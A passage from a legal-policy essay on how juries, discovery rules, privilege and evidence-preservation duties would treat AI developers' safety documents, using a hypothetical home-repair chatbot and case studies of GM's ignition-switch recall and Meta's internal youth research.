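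This disagreement affects negligence as well as punishment. Viscusi reports in *Jurors, Judges, and the Mistreatment of Risk by the Courts* that mock jurors misapplied negligence rules, with the largest errors when a very large loss was very unlikely. Safety frameworks are meant to address these risks. If jurors are inclined to demand almost any precaution against a catastrophe, a developer could lose such a case whether or not its own framework called for the precaution.

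### Hindsight and the railway experiment

Jurors know that the accident happened, and this could change how they read a company's rule. The home-repair company may have added its ban on live wiring as an extra margin of safety, but once a user is badly hurt, the ban may look like something any sensible company would have enforced. Psychologists call this hindsight bias, the tendency to overestimate how predictable an outcome was after learning of it.

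Viscusi attributed the car results partly to hindsight. MacCoun replied that every participant knew about the accident, so hindsight alone could not explain why some versions produced larger awards than others. Viscusi also had no evidence that people who read about a risk analysis thought an accident had been more likely.

An earlier experiment, reported in Hastie and Viscusi's *What Juries Can't Do Well* (1998), tested hindsight more directly by asking 277 members of the public and 95 state judges about a railway that regulators had ordered to stop using a dangerous stretch of track. Some participants decided whether to lift the order. Others learned that trains had kept running lawfully before the order took effect and that an accident had damaged a river and nearby businesses, then decided whether the railway should pay punitive damages. Among the public, 33% of those deciding about the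 order sided against the railway, compared with 67% of those told about the accident. Among judges, the shares were 15% and 25%.

These figures probably exaggerate the effect of hindsight, because the two groups answered different questions. Someone might think that a railway should be free to run trains at its own risk but should pay heavily if one crashes. The participants' estimates of the danger are better evidence of the effect. Both the public and the judges rated a serious accident as almost twice as likely when they knew one had happened, even though the researchers had told them to judge the danger as it appeared before the accident.

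In *Juries, Hindsight, and Punitive Damage Awards*, Lempert (1999) argued that the study did not justify its recommendation to take punitive damages away from juries, because the participants never deliberated and discussion might correct some individual errors. Lempert also argued that an accident provides useful information about risk, so people may estimate the danger better after it than before. That is a fair point about managing future risks, but it is less helpful in a negligence case, where jurors must ask what the company should have known at the time.

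Hastie and Viscusi (2002), in *Juries, Hindsight, and Punitive Damages Awards*, agreed that the lack of deliberation was a reason for caution, but cited research in which groups did little to correct strong individual biases. MacCoun mentions studies in which groups were somewhat less prone to hindsight bias than individuals. Either way, some hindsight bias among real jurors is likely, as Lempert accepted. But excluding a company's rule would not remove it, because jurors who know about the shock will tend to think the company should have foreseen it whether or not they see the system prompt.

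### The gap between a survey and a trial

In Viscusi's experiments, individuals read a short summary and wrote down an answer, with no lawyer arguing the company's case. *Empirical Analysis of Juries in Tort Cases* explains that leaving out cross-examination can make a mock trial's results a poorer guide to real trials. MacCoun reasonably argues that such experiments can show that a bias exists but are unsuitable for estimating its size in actual trials.

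Feigenson cites a study of 74 counties in which real juries awarded punitive damages in 8.6% of the product liability cases that plaintiffs won between 1988 and 1990, about a tenth of the 85% rate in Viscusi's car experiments. The two rates are not directly comparable, because plaintiffs do not always seek punitive damages and judges can refuse to put the question to the jury. But the gap is large enough that the 85% rate should not be read as a forecast of real verdicts.

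Deliberation would not necessarily make jurors more lenient toward companies. Feigenson reviews experiments in which mock juries discussed their awards, and the discussion made the amounts larger and less predictable. A few angry jurors may persuade the rest to increase the sum. Critics are still right that the results of studies without deliberation are less certain.

Exxon's funding is another reason for caution. The company paid for research critical of punitive damages while it was appealing a jury's $5 billion punitive award over the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill. The 1998 railway article acknowledges support from Exxon, the National Science Foundation and a Harvard research centre. The car experiments reappeared in a 2002 book of jury research that ExxonMobil had partly sponsored, but this does not establish that Exxon paid for those experiments. Viscusi told Multinational Monitor's *The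 Front* (1999) that Exxon had provided money only in 1998, for several projects.

In 2008 the U.S. Supreme Court reduced the *Valdez* award but declined to rely on the book and several related articles because Exxon had partly funded the work. Epstein and Clarke (2010), in *Academic Integrity and Legal Scholarship in the Wake of Exxon Shipping*, think courts should judge research by its methods. They point out that if courts ignore studies whose funding is disclosed, researchers have a reason to hide it. They are right that funding alone is a poor reason to reject a result, especially when the article describes its methods in enough detail for others to criticise them.

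Lempert's concern is harder to answer. Even if every funded study is sound, a company can choose which questions to fund and so leave policymakers with lopsided evidence. One experiment in the book illustrates how this could happen. Its mock juries considered four real cases in which courts had ultimately ruled out punitive damages, and 58% of the juries awarded them. Feigenson notes that the juries could differ from the courts only by awarding punitive damages. Without cases that warranted such damages, the experiment could not show whether juries also let companies off too easily.

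### Whether a judge's instructions help

Wigmore wanted judges to admit company rules with a caution, and Michigan now requires one. This compromise depends on jurors understanding and following the caution.

Experiments give some reason to doubt that jurors follow instructions. Viscusi (2002) gave mock jurors model instructions designed to produce economically efficient punitive damages, and found that the jurors were unwilling or unable to follow them. Lempert mentions an experiment by Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski in which a judge's simple warning about hindsight had no effect on mock jurors who did not deliberate.

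Lawyers may be better than judges at reducing jurors' hindsight bias. MacCoun cites some evidence that a defence lawyer can do this in closing argument. In the home-repair case, the company's lawyer could easily remind jurors that the chatbot had refused thousands of similar requests and that nobody knew which user would receive the dangerous answer. Hastie and Viscusi doubt that such appeals would work when jurors are deciding whether a company was reckless, but they don't test this.

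In the experiment with four real cases, mock juries that discussed the legally relevant issues were less likely to award punitive damages. This may be because instructions work when jurors pay attention to them, or because jurors who had already decided to punish the company saw little reason to go through the legal conditions.

None of these was a limiting instruction, which might be easier to follow than a warning about hindsight. Jurors can't forget that an accident happened, but they can decide what reasonable care required before they consider the company's rule, as the judge in *Danbois* told them to. Following a limiting instruction is also much easier than learning an economic theory of punishment.

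Jurors told not to treat a company's rule as the legal standard still need some other way to decide what reasonable care required. If the company's own ban is the only concrete standard in evidence, they may well adopt it even while trying to follow the judge's instruction. An expert who explains what testing and filtering can achieve might therefore do more to prevent this than a carefully worded instruction.

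### Testing the question directly

Viscusi's participants did not have to decide whether the carmaker was negligent, because they were told that courts had already awarded compensation. The company also had not broken a safety rule. In the version closest to a rule violation, the company did not use a staff engineer's analysis, and the median award was $3 million, compared with $1 million when there was no analysis. But ignoring an engineer's calculation is different from disobeying a rule that the company itself adopted.

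A direct test could use the home-repair case. One group of mock jurors would learn that the company knew its chatbot sometimes gave directions for live wiring but had no rule against it. A second group would also learn that the company knew, but would see a ban on such directions in the system prompt. Because the company's knowledge would be the same in both versions, any difference in the rate of negligence findings would come from the broken rule. A third group would see the ban and hear a limiting instruction. To have a good chance of detecting a rise from 50% to 60%, the researchers would need nearly 400 people in each group, several times as many as in Viscusi's second experiment.

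Most states let jurors treat a broken rule as some evidence of carelessness, so a higher rate in the second group would not by itself prove that jurors had misused the ban. To check for misuse, the researchers could add a rule that hardly anyone thinks reasonable care requires, such as a ban on advice about changing light bulbs. If mock jurors still found the company negligent when the chatbot gave sensible advice about a bulb and someone was hurt, they would be treating the company's rule as the law.

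### What carries over to AI documents

The car experiments are weak evidence about how jurors would treat a system prompt or a model specification. Unlike a cost-benefit memo, which records a decision to accept a danger, a safety instruction records an attempt to prevent one. Jurors offended by a company that puts a price on lives may feel differently about a company that told its chatbot never to explain live wiring.

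They are more relevant to documents that record how much risk a developer chose to accept, such as the home-repair company's notes on its remaining error rate and on the switched-off filter. A plaintiff's lawyer could present either note much as lawyers presented Chrysler's calculation, by comparing a small convenience with one person's serious injury. A lawyer could do the same with OpenAI's test for reporting users to the police, which weighs users' privacy against strangers' safety.

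The results for the company that explained its other safety work suggest how a developer might respond. The home-repair company could show jurors the dangerous answers its filter stopped and the harmless questions a stricter filter would have blocked, so that they see what the decision achieved as well as whom it hurt. However, if the company's note also said it would spend up to $3 million to prevent a death, jurors might use that figure as their starting point for punitive damages, as they did with Viscusi's carmaker.

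## Whether writing less down keeps evidence out of court

A company worried about how jurors would use a figure like that $3 million might leave it out of the note, or write no note at all. The other side's lawyers would have one less document, but they could still use discovery to demand data, messages and sworn answers, and a chatbot produces a great deal of evidence even without a written policy.

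### From the request to the trial

Suppose the home-repair user sues in federal court. Their lawyer asks for every version of the system prompt used that year, any staff rules on electrical advice, and all tests of the chatbot's answers about wiring. The company must hand over any unprivileged material relevant to a claim or defence, if the effort is proportional to the needs of the case. Judges consider how much money is at stake, which side has the information, and what it would cost to produce. A system prompt would readily pass this test because it is short, clearly relevant and easy to find.

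The company will probably object that its prompt is a trade secret. Judges usually respond with a protective order, which lets the other side's lawyers and experts read a document but forbids them to publish it or use it outside the case. Privacy objections often get a similar answer. In the copyright suits that news organisations and authors have brought against OpenAI in New York, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered the company to hand over 20 million ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Fails to Halt Disclosure of 20 Million ChatGPT Logs* (2025), she found that OpenAI had not shown how its users' privacy was still at risk with those details removed and a protective order in place.

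Someone might also object that jurors could never see the rule. McLaughlin (1960) considered this in *Schneider v. D. C. Transit System, Inc*. Sara Schneider, who said she had fallen while getting off a bus, asked for the bus company's rules for its employees. Lawyers for both sides agreed that the company had to produce the rules if a court might admit them at trial. Judge McLaughlin had not read them and did not decide whether jurors should. He cited the 1956 count in favour of admitting such rules, found the company's rules "at least potentially admissible", and ordered the company to produce them.

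The current federal rule goes further and lets a party obtain information in discovery even if it would be inadmissible at trial. New York's exclusion of strict rules, or even Virginia's exclusion of all private rules, would therefore not necessarily stop the user's lawyer from reading the ban on live wiring. Even if jurors never saw the ban, the lawyer could find out who added it and ask that engineer under oath what prompted it. If the answer is an earlier accident, the user has evidence, independent of the ban, of what the company knew.

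### What exists when nobody wrote a policy

A company with no written policy on wiring still needs instructions to run its chatbot. Engineers normally keep prompts and filters in a system that records each change, its date and its author. The training data may also show what the company wanted. If the people who rated sample answers consistently marked down directions for live wiring, the company had a rule in practice.

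Employees also write things that aren't policies. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that in March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce portions of a journal kept by its president, Greg Brockman. The same order covered 88 million more conversation logs from before OpenAI added a filter to stop ChatGPT reproducing protected text. Logs like these can be evidence of what a model did before a safeguard existed, even if the company never studied the problem.

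Unwritten practices can also come out in testimony. Under Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 30(b)(6), a company must choose someone to testify on its behalf about listed topics and prepare that person to give the information reasonably available to it. The user's lawyer could ask what staff do when the software flags a dangerous conversation, and the company would have to prepare its witness for that question. OpenAI's witness, Vinnie Monaco, had to testify again after Magistrate Judge Wang found that he "was not sufficiently or properly prepared" (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, *Magistrate Judge Wang just issued an important ruling on discovery disputes*, 2026).

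That second deposition led to a dispute over whether OpenAI had concealed its ability to search its own data. The New York Times and other news organisations, filing together as News Plaintiffs (2026), allege that for two years OpenAI wrongly told the court it could not readily search its training data and chat logs for their articles. They had found the name Project Giraffe in a document and a source code directory, and they say Monaco's testimony in April 2026 revealed the searches OpenAI had already run. OpenAI rejects this account and, according to MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets’ sanctions motion seeks to ‘rewrite history’* (2026), replies that the plaintiffs want an "end run around proving their case". Whoever is right, the plaintiffs pieced together this part of their case from file names and testimony.

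It took the plaintiffs a long time, though, which is the best argument that writing less down protects a company. By their own count, they filed at least fourteen motions and attended eleven hearings. A national newspaper can afford that, but one injured person usually can't. Proportionality also limits what a judge will order in a small case.

The home-repair company's logs show the difficulty. Suppose it stores 10 million conversations a year, of which 100,000 concern live wiring and 20 contain dangerous directions. A random sample of 50,000 conversations would include about 500 on live wiring but would have only about a one-in-ten chance of including even one dangerous answer. Searching the whole archive for words about wiring would find most of the 20, but the user would have to know how to ask for that search, and an expert would have to read the results. A test report stating that the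 chatbot fails once in every 5,000 questions about live wiring would make both steps unnecessary.

Writing less therefore makes some facts more expensive to prove without making them disappear. It helps a company less when the company faces many similar claims, because the plaintiffs can share the cost of finding the evidence. For example, a San Francisco court has coordinated suits that families brought against OpenAI, and those families can share this cost.

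### Legal advice and preparation for a lawsuit

Instead of writing less, a company could ask its lawyers to do the writing. Attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications between a client and a lawyer made to get or give legal advice, but it does not protect the underlying facts. If an engineer emails the company's lawyer to ask about the legal risk of a chatbot that fails once in 5,000 questions, the user cannot demand the email but can ask the engineer for the failure rate.

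Stein (2026), in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*, applied this distinction to two deleted datasets. In 2018 an OpenAI employee downloaded pirated books, which the company used to train GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. OpenAI deleted the datasets in mid-2022. Its lawyers later told the authors suing it that it had deleted them "due to their non-use", then claimed that all its reasons were privileged. Wang ruled that OpenAI had given up the privilege, partly by disclosing one of the reasons.

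Judge Stein, who supervises the litigation, overturned that ruling. The statement about non-use contained no legal advice, so OpenAI had not waived privilege by making it. Applying the same distinction between legal advice and facts, Stein also thought OpenAI's lawyers had been wrong to stop a witness from answering a question about non-privileged facts behind the deletion.

Keeping legal advice secret limits what a company can argue at trial. A defendant waives the privilege if it relies on its lawyers' advice to support its defence, or claims that it believed its conduct was lawful. Denying that it acted wilfully does not by itself waive the privilege. OpenAI had told the court that it would not present a good-faith defence, and Stein treated that promise as necessary to keep the privilege. The Missouri electricity cooperative that avoided punitive damages partly because of legal advice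 could hardly have relied on that advice in its defence while keeping it secret.

Companies sometimes hold whole safety reviews under a lawyer's supervision, and attorney-client privilege can protect these reviews. The Ninth Circuit (2025), a federal appeals court, held that the privilege covered the internal review meetings of the San Diego County Sheriff's Department, in which its chief legal adviser took part. One judge dissented and would have given more weight to the trial judge's finding about the meetings' primary purpose. Primary purpose is the main difficulty for an AI developer, because a review that engineers need to decide whether to launch a chatbot is mostly an engineering review, even if a lawyer chairs it.

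Labeling a document privileged does not make it privileged. In *Epic Games, Inc. v. Google LLC*, an antitrust case about Google's app store, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California (2024) described "troubling evidence" that Google employees, including its chief executive, had improperly claimed the privilege. A judge who finds a few improper claims will probably examine the rest more closely.

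The work-product rule protects documents that a party or its representatives prepare because they expect a lawsuit. This protection is weaker than attorney-client privilege because a judge can order disclosure if the other side has a substantial need for the material and cannot get the equivalent without undue hardship. Lawyers' opinions about the case get much stronger protection. If the home-repair company's lawyer orders new tests after the user threatens to sue, the results are probably work product.

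The 5,000 test questions that the company ran before launch are not work product, because it would have run them without any prospect of a lawsuit. The fact that the testing was routine also helps the company introduce the log at trial as a business record. A log that staff keep as part of their ordinary work is therefore available to both sides. A report that lawyers commission for a lawsuit is usually hard for either side to use, so a company can't easily withhold a record from its opponent and still rely on it at trial.

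### The proposed privilege for self-criticism

Some companies have asked courts to protect candid safety reviews whether or not a lawyer was involved. This proposed privilege for self-critical analysis goes back to *Bredice v. Doctors Hospital* (1970), in which a federal court in the District of Columbia protected the minutes of hospital staff meetings about improving patient care. The court thought the public had an important interest in hospitals criticising their own work.

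*Dowling v. American Hawaii Cruises, Inc.* (Hall, 1992) is the most useful decision for AI developers because it concerned an ordinary safety review. Kevin Dowling, first mate on a cruise ship, slipped and seriously injured his back. He blamed oil leaking from a fitting that guides the mooring lines, and asked for the minutes of the ship's safety committee. The company produced heavily redacted extracts from four meetings and withheld the rest as self-critical analysis. The trial court allowed this, and the jury found that the company had not been negligent.

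The Ninth Circuit ordered a new trial and held that no such privilege protects routine reviews a company conducts before an accident. Judge Hall noted that the minutes could show whether the company knew of the leak, thought it dangerous, and had assigned anyone to repair it. Protecting such reviews would also make it very hard to prove the malice needed for punitive damages.

Hall rejected the argument that discovery would discourage companies from holding reviews. She thought disclosure would "rarely, if ever" stop them, because companies want to avoid accidents, lawsuits and a bad reputation. She noted that carmakers kept testing their cars after a memo on costs led to enormous punitive damages against Ford. That is some evidence that companies keep testing, but it doesn't show how frankly they record the results, which is part of Ramakrishnan's concern. A safety committee could, for example,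 meet every month and record almost nothing in its minutes.

Hall was more sympathetic to protecting investigations made after an accident. She did not disagree with an earlier decision to protect the opinions and recommendations in a railway's accident report, because a company that already expects a lawsuit is more likely to hold back. The distinction resembles the one in Rule 407, which excludes evidence of later repairs but not of earlier precautions. Protection for such reports would help the home-repair company, whose most candid writing may be in the report explaining why the old prompt failed. But the company could not count on that protection, since the Ninth Circuit wrote in *Union Pacific v. Mower* (2000) that it had never recognised the privilege.

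Other courts have been divided. Lindsay and Solbakken, in *Dispelling Suspicions as to the Existence of the Self-Evaluative Privilege*, describe the privilege's "badgered existence" in the federal courts of their region, which includes New York. Environmental Law Reporter (1995) lists decisions that extended it beyond medicine, for example to a defence contractor's assessment of its equal employment practices. Foley & Lardner's *Can the Self-Critical Analysis Privilege Protect Sensitive Company Product Evaluations?* describes *Tice v. American Airlines*, in which the privilege also succeeded. The plaintiffs in that case alleged age discrimination and wanted reports by the airline's private consultants. The home-repair user, by contrast, would be asking for a safety review of the thing that caused the injury.

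Courts that accept the privilege usually require that the company wrote the document as a critical review of itself, that the public has a strong interest in such reviews, that disclosure would discourage them, and that the company kept the document confidential. A published safety framework is not confidential, and a system prompt is not a review. The risk reviews and test reports that a company is most tempted not to write come closer to meeting the requirements, but under *Dowling* the company would still have to hand them over. Statutes protect some medical reviews more firmly.

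### When a company must stop deleting

Discovery rules require a company to keep relevant existing evidence once it knows or should know that a lawsuit is likely, but they do not require it to write anything down. The company must then suspend any routine deletion that would destroy the evidence, which lawyers call a litigation hold. Destroying such evidence or failing to keep it is spoliation.

For the home-repair company, a message to customer support saying that the chatbot's directions had put someone in hospital would probably be enough to trigger the duty to preserve evidence. Knowing that a user might get a shock would not be enough, because every company would then have to keep everything for ever. It is less clear when the duty begins for a company that has already faced several similar suits. OpenAI, for example, would struggle to argue that it could not foresee a claim once it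 knew that another teenager who died by suicide had been using ChatGPT.

In federal court, Rule 37(e) sets out what a judge may do when a party loses electronic records. Allman (2024), in *The Ubiquitous Role of the Specific "Intent to Deprive" Requirement*, describes the 2015 revision of the rule as an attempt to create a single standard. The rule applies only if the party should have kept the records for litigation, lost them because it did not take reasonable steps to preserve them, and cannot restore or replace them. If the loss harms the other side, the judge may order measures no greater than necessary to cure the harm, such as letting the parties tell jurors about the missing records.

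The severe penalties require a finding that the party intended to deprive its opponent of the evidence. The judge may then instruct jurors to presume that the missing records were unfavourable, or decide the whole case against that party. The U.S. District Court for the District of Maryland wrote in *Fowler v. Tenth Planet, Inc*, "Negligent or even grossly negligent behavior will not suffice."

These rules treat the different ways of having no record very differently:

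| What the company does | Home-repair example | Response under the discovery rules |
|---|---|---|
| Never writes the record | Staff discuss the failure rate but nobody notes it down | None |
| Deletes on a schedule before a claim is foreseeable | The system erases conversations after 30 days | Normally none |
| Lets the schedule run after a claim is foreseeable | The user complains on 12 June, and the June logs disappear in July | Measures to cure the harm, if the company failed to take reasonable steps |
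| Deletes to keep evidence from the other side | An engineer erases bad test results after the complaint | A presumption against the company, or loss of the case |

The first row concerns only discovery. Jurors can still decide that a careful company would have measured the failure rate, and a statute may require the company to keep a record even if the discovery rules do not.

A short deletion schedule can also remove a lot of evidence lawfully. With a 30-day schedule and a complaint filed promptly, only about 8,000 of the year's 100,000 conversations on live wiring would survive, and one or two of them would contain dangerous directions. But the company would also have erased most of the refusals it would want to show a jury.

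The Google rulings show how a lawful deletion schedule can become spoliation. Google's internal chat system erased many messages after 24 hours unless an employee chose to save them, and Google still left that choice to employees after the lawsuits over its app store began. In the Epic case, the court found that Google had "willfully failed to preserve" relevant messages. The judge let jurors infer that the missing messages would have hurt Google, and in December 2023 they found against the company. In the government's case over Google's search business, a different judge criticised the same practice but imposed no penalty, because a penalty would not have changed the decision on liability.

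### The ChatGPT logs

The orders about ChatGPT logs concern a harder problem because users had requested many of the deletions. The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023. In January 2025 Wang refused to make the company keep every conversation, but asked whether it could set aside the deleted ones or remove users' names and, if not, "why you can't, as opposed to why you would not". By May she still had no satisfactory answer. Wang (2025), in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*, then ordered OpenAI to preserve all output logs that it would otherwise delete, even if users had asked for deletion or privacy laws required it.

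OpenAI objected that it already kept tens of billions of conversations, so the deleted ones would add little. Wang replied the next day that the deleted conversations might be different, because a person who had used ChatGPT to get around a newspaper's paywall might hear about the lawsuit and delete the evidence. When Stein upheld the order in June, he called it a "permissible inference" that some users would delete chats because they were infringing copyright, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025).

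That inference might not apply to an injury case. A user who got bad advice about a socket has no obvious reason to hide it, so the surviving conversations could be a fair sample of the chatbot's answers. Conversations about suicide may be different, because people may well delete them.

The order was also very broad. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) ended OpenAI's duty to save newly deleted data as of 26 September. It still had to keep what it had already saved, except for data from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom, according to MLex's *OpenAI freed from US chat-preservation order in discovery deal with news outlets* (2025). An injured person would rarely need anything so broad. The user's own conversations, similar ones from the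 same period, and the relevant prompts and test records would normally be enough.

The parties still disagree about whether OpenAI obeyed the order while it was in force. The News Plaintiffs allege that OpenAI kept deleting conversations and therefore had to replace about 5% of the 20 million in the agreed sample. In July 2026 they asked the court to tell jurors that OpenAI had deleted billions of logs. OpenAI denied in August that it had obstructed discovery. For the harshest penalties under Rule 37(e), the plaintiffs would have to show that OpenAI meant to keep the evidence from them. A company that was following its users' deletion settings has an innocent explanation, but that explanation is much weaker for anything it deleted after Wang had ordered it to stop. Under a separate part of Rule 37, judges can punish disobedience to a discovery order without proof of that intent.

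State courts have their own rules on lost evidence, and most of the injury suits against OpenAI are in California's courts. California's Evidence Code lets jurors consider a party's wilful suppression of evidence, so deliberate deletion is dangerous there too.

A chatbot company also has to think about preserving the model, because the user's expert needs the June model to compare the March and May prompts fairly. If the home-repair company rents that model from a larger developer, the developer may retire it before the trial, and saving the prompt will not bring it back. As soon as it received the complaint, a careful company would ask the developer to keep a copy of the model, and it would save that request in case the developer refused.

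## Whether companies exposed to lawsuits write more or less

The duty to preserve evidence does not cover records that a company never made. Ramakrishnan expects the threat of lawsuits to keep companies from writing many of them, while Kierans and colleagues expect careful developers to document more. The ideal test would compare what companies recorded before and after they faced lawsuits, and include similar companies that never faced any. But records that were never written are very hard to count, so much of the evidence comes from individual companies whose documents became public after something went badly wrong.

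### General Motors and the words to avoid

In February 2014 General Motors (GM) began recalling cars with an ignition switch that could slip out of the "run" position, cutting the power and sometimes stopping the airbags from deploying. The recall soon covered about 2.2 million vehicles in the United States. Automotive Fleet's *GM Resolves NHTSA Oversight* (2017) links the switches to 124 deaths and 275 injuries. A carmaker that decides its vehicles have a safety-related defect must notify the federal regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), within five working days. In NHTSA's *Consent Order* (2014), GM admitted missing that deadline and agreed to pay $35 million, the maximum penalty.

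NHTSA attached slides from a January 2008 GM training session for engineers who worked on car interiors. In the last dozen slides, which covered documentation, GM advised the engineers to "write smart" and to imagine how they would react if a newspaper reported their words. It listed nearly 70 words and phrases to avoid. Engineering reports don't need some of these, such as "Kevorkianesque" and "rolling sarcophagus", but the list also included "defect", "dangerous", "failure", "problem" and "safety". GM suggested calling a problem an "issue", "condition" or "matter", and writing that a defective part "does not perform to design".

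The slides leave little doubt that lawsuits were one reason. GM's example was a memo that a plaintiff's lawyers had shown to a jury in a case against DaimlerChrysler. NHTSA had wanted a survey on why some vehicles slipped from park into reverse. In the memo, a DaimlerChrysler manager listed the risk that the survey could give "product liability credence to a hypothesis we have long ignored." This is very close to the reasoning Ramakrishnan describes. But GM presented the memo as a lesson in wording, under the heading "State only the Facts".

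Regulation may have been another reason. The five-day deadline depends on a decision that a safety-related defect exists, and an engineer who writes "condition" makes that decision less likely. The slides also mention recalls and NHTSA investigations in the news. A legal duty to report dangers can therefore itself give staff a reason to avoid naming them.

Some of GM's advice would have improved its records. GM had reviewed ten weeks of safety comments from people who drove company cars and judged the language in 34% of them inappropriate. It gave "This is a lawsuit waiting to happen" as an example of bad wording. One of its good examples described windscreen wipers that ran for three or four seconds and then stopped for seven or eight minutes, which is much more useful to whoever has to repair them. The same training session included frank accounts of GM's mistakes. According to one, inadequate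 testing led to faulty headliner trim in 67,000 vehicles, after the department had changed managers four times in four years.

So the slides discouraged engineers from writing down how serious the facts were, but did not tell them to record fewer facts. Under the same advice, an engineer at the home-repair company could still report that the chatbot gave directions for live wiring in four of 5,000 tests. The injured user's lawyer would have the failure rate, but no engineer's statement that it was dangerous. Without such a statement, it would be harder to prove that executives consciously disregarded the danger, and a busy executive would be more likely to miss it.

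NHTSA (2014) criticised GM for discouraging employees from using words it considered essential, and called for a change in GM's corporate philosophy. GM agreed that its training would expressly disavow statements discouraging those words, a commitment that continues after the three-year order ends. The order does not attribute the late recall to GM's list of discouraged words, and the slides do not show how many engineers followed it.

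There is more direct evidence of people writing less. GM hired the lawyer Anton Valukas to investigate the recall, and some employees told him they took no notes at important safety meetings because they believed the company's lawyers did not want any. This may have been a convenient excuse. Even so, staff can stop writing things down because of what they think the lawyers want, whatever the written policy is.

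### Meta's research in court

Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, hired social scientists more than ten years ago to study how its services affected users. In March 2026 the company lost two jury trials in two days, and its internal research was part of the evidence against it. Currier (2026) quotes a CNBC report on the verdicts, according to which researchers' work "can become a liability."

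In the first trial, New Mexico's attorney general accused Meta of misleading the public about the dangers its platforms posed to children. The jury found 75,000 violations of the state's consumer protection law and imposed the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each, $375 million in total. The next day, a Los Angeles jury found that negligence by Meta and YouTube had harmed a young woman who said she became addicted to social media as a child. *Jury Returns Verdict Of $6M In 'Addiction' Trial Against Meta, YouTube* (Mealey's, 2026) reports $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages, of which Meta owed $2.1 million. The trial judge refused in June to overturn the verdict, and Meta appealed in July (ABC News, *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame*, 2026).

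The New Mexico case had a second phase without a jury, in which Judge Bryan Biedscheid decided that Meta had contributed to a public nuisance, meaning an unreasonable interference with a right shared by the general public. His ruling, the New Mexico First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026), relies repeatedly on the company's own studies:

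| Date | Internal document | What Meta's staff recorded |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Report on design features | Autoplay, endless scrolling and some notifications were "addictive-like" |
| June 2019 | Study of inappropriate contact with children | 26% of the people Instagram recommended to "groomers" were teenagers |
| May 2020 | "Teen Fundamentals", which drew on nearly 80 product studies | Teenagers' immature judgment makes them "very vulnerable" |
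| August 2022 | "Late Night Use" | 18.3% of teenagers using Instagram in a week showed signs of problematic use |
| June 2023 | "Youth Well-being" | The youngest users were the most likely to feel that the app interfered with their lives |

The research was especially damaging in New Mexico because it contradicted what Meta told the public. According to MLex, the state argued that Meta's assurances about teenagers' safety conflicted with its findings, many of which it kept secret. A company could avoid that accusation by publishing its research or making fewer reassuring statements, so the verdict does not simply reward companies that study less. The negligence case in Los Angeles creates a less helpful incentive, because research there can help prove that a company knew of a danger even if it never reassured anyone.

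A federal trial of state attorneys general's claims against Meta began in Oakland that August. OPB's *California says states, Meta agree to $17 billion settlement* (2026) reports that the whistleblower Arturo Béjar testified that internal studies had found much higher rates of harmful experiences among young users than Meta acknowledged. Before the end of the trial's second week, Meta agreed to pay up to $17.1 billion to 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories, according to JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026). Claims Journal's *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial Testing Claims Social Media Caused Depression* (2026) reports that Meta settled with another teenager in October, in the middle of a trial. The plaintiffs also had former employees, outside experts and the visible design of the apps as evidence, so the settlements can't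 be attributed to Meta's research alone, but other companies' lawyers will certainly have noticed them.

### Whether Meta changed what it studies

The dates in the table are some evidence that Meta did not suddenly stop putting its research in writing after a leak and lawsuits. Frances Haugen, a former employee, leaked many of Meta's internal studies in 2021, and families were suing the company by 2022. Meta's researchers still produced the presentations of August 2022 and June 2023.

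Meta's researchers may have worked under stricter rules after Haugen's leak. In 2025, four current and former employees gave Congress documents about the company's research on children and virtual reality. They alleged that Meta changed its policy on sensitive research about six weeks after the leak. They said the company suggested that researchers either involve lawyers, so that attorney-client privilege would protect their communications, or describe findings more vaguely and avoid terms such as "illegal". Meta denied suppressing research and said it had approved nearly 180 studies on social issues in its virtual reality division since the start of 2022. That figure suggests that research continued, but it does not show which proposals Meta rejected or how freely the researchers could write.

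The allegation closely resembles GM's word list, and the accompanying documents make it better evidence than most. But the policy followed a leak, which may make a company more secretive even if it doesn't fear lawsuits.

Evidence of a change since the 2026 verdicts is thinner. Tech Defused reports that Brian Boland, a former Facebook executive who testified in both trials, thinks research teams once worked with relative freedom and no longer seem to. Boland had already left the company and gave no count of studies. The same article mentions that some technology companies have cut their safety research teams, but they might equally have done so to save money. Two days after the Los Angeles verdict, a source in Bloomberg Government's *Social Media Verdicts Spur Online Product Safety Reassessments* (2026) predicted the opposite, that companies would reassess their platforms and make sure they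 understood them.

The case outcomes also make research depend less on Meta's willingness to do it. Biedscheid ordered the company to keep its data library open to outside researchers and let university oversight boards, instead of Meta, decide who qualifies. According to IAPP, the multistate settlement will create an independent research foundation, and Meta will share data with it from users who consent. Outsiders still cannot easily test a feature before the company releases it, when a warning would be most useful.

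Biedscheid wrote that Meta "expressed exasperated surprise" that teenagers were not using its AI chatbots as intended. He thought misuse was "not only foreseeable but reasonably expected", and pointed out that Meta had spent much of the trial explaining how teenagers get around its safety tools. A developer may therefore have notice of a danger from its experience with older products, even if it has never studied the new one.

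### Harassment policies as a legal defence

American employers have written a great deal when they expected it to protect them. In 1998, the U.S. Supreme Court held in *Faragher v. City of Boca Raton* and *Burlington Industries v. Ellerth* that an employer can be liable when a supervisor sexually harasses an employee. If the employee has not been dismissed, demoted or similarly punished, the employer can defend itself by proving both that it took reasonable care to prevent and correct harassment and that the employee unreasonably failed to use the procedures it offered.

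A written policy with a complaints procedure is the usual way to prove the first part, but the policy has to reach the people it is meant to protect. Boca Raton had a policy but never gave it to the lifeguards at the beach where Beth Ann Faragher worked, and the city lost.

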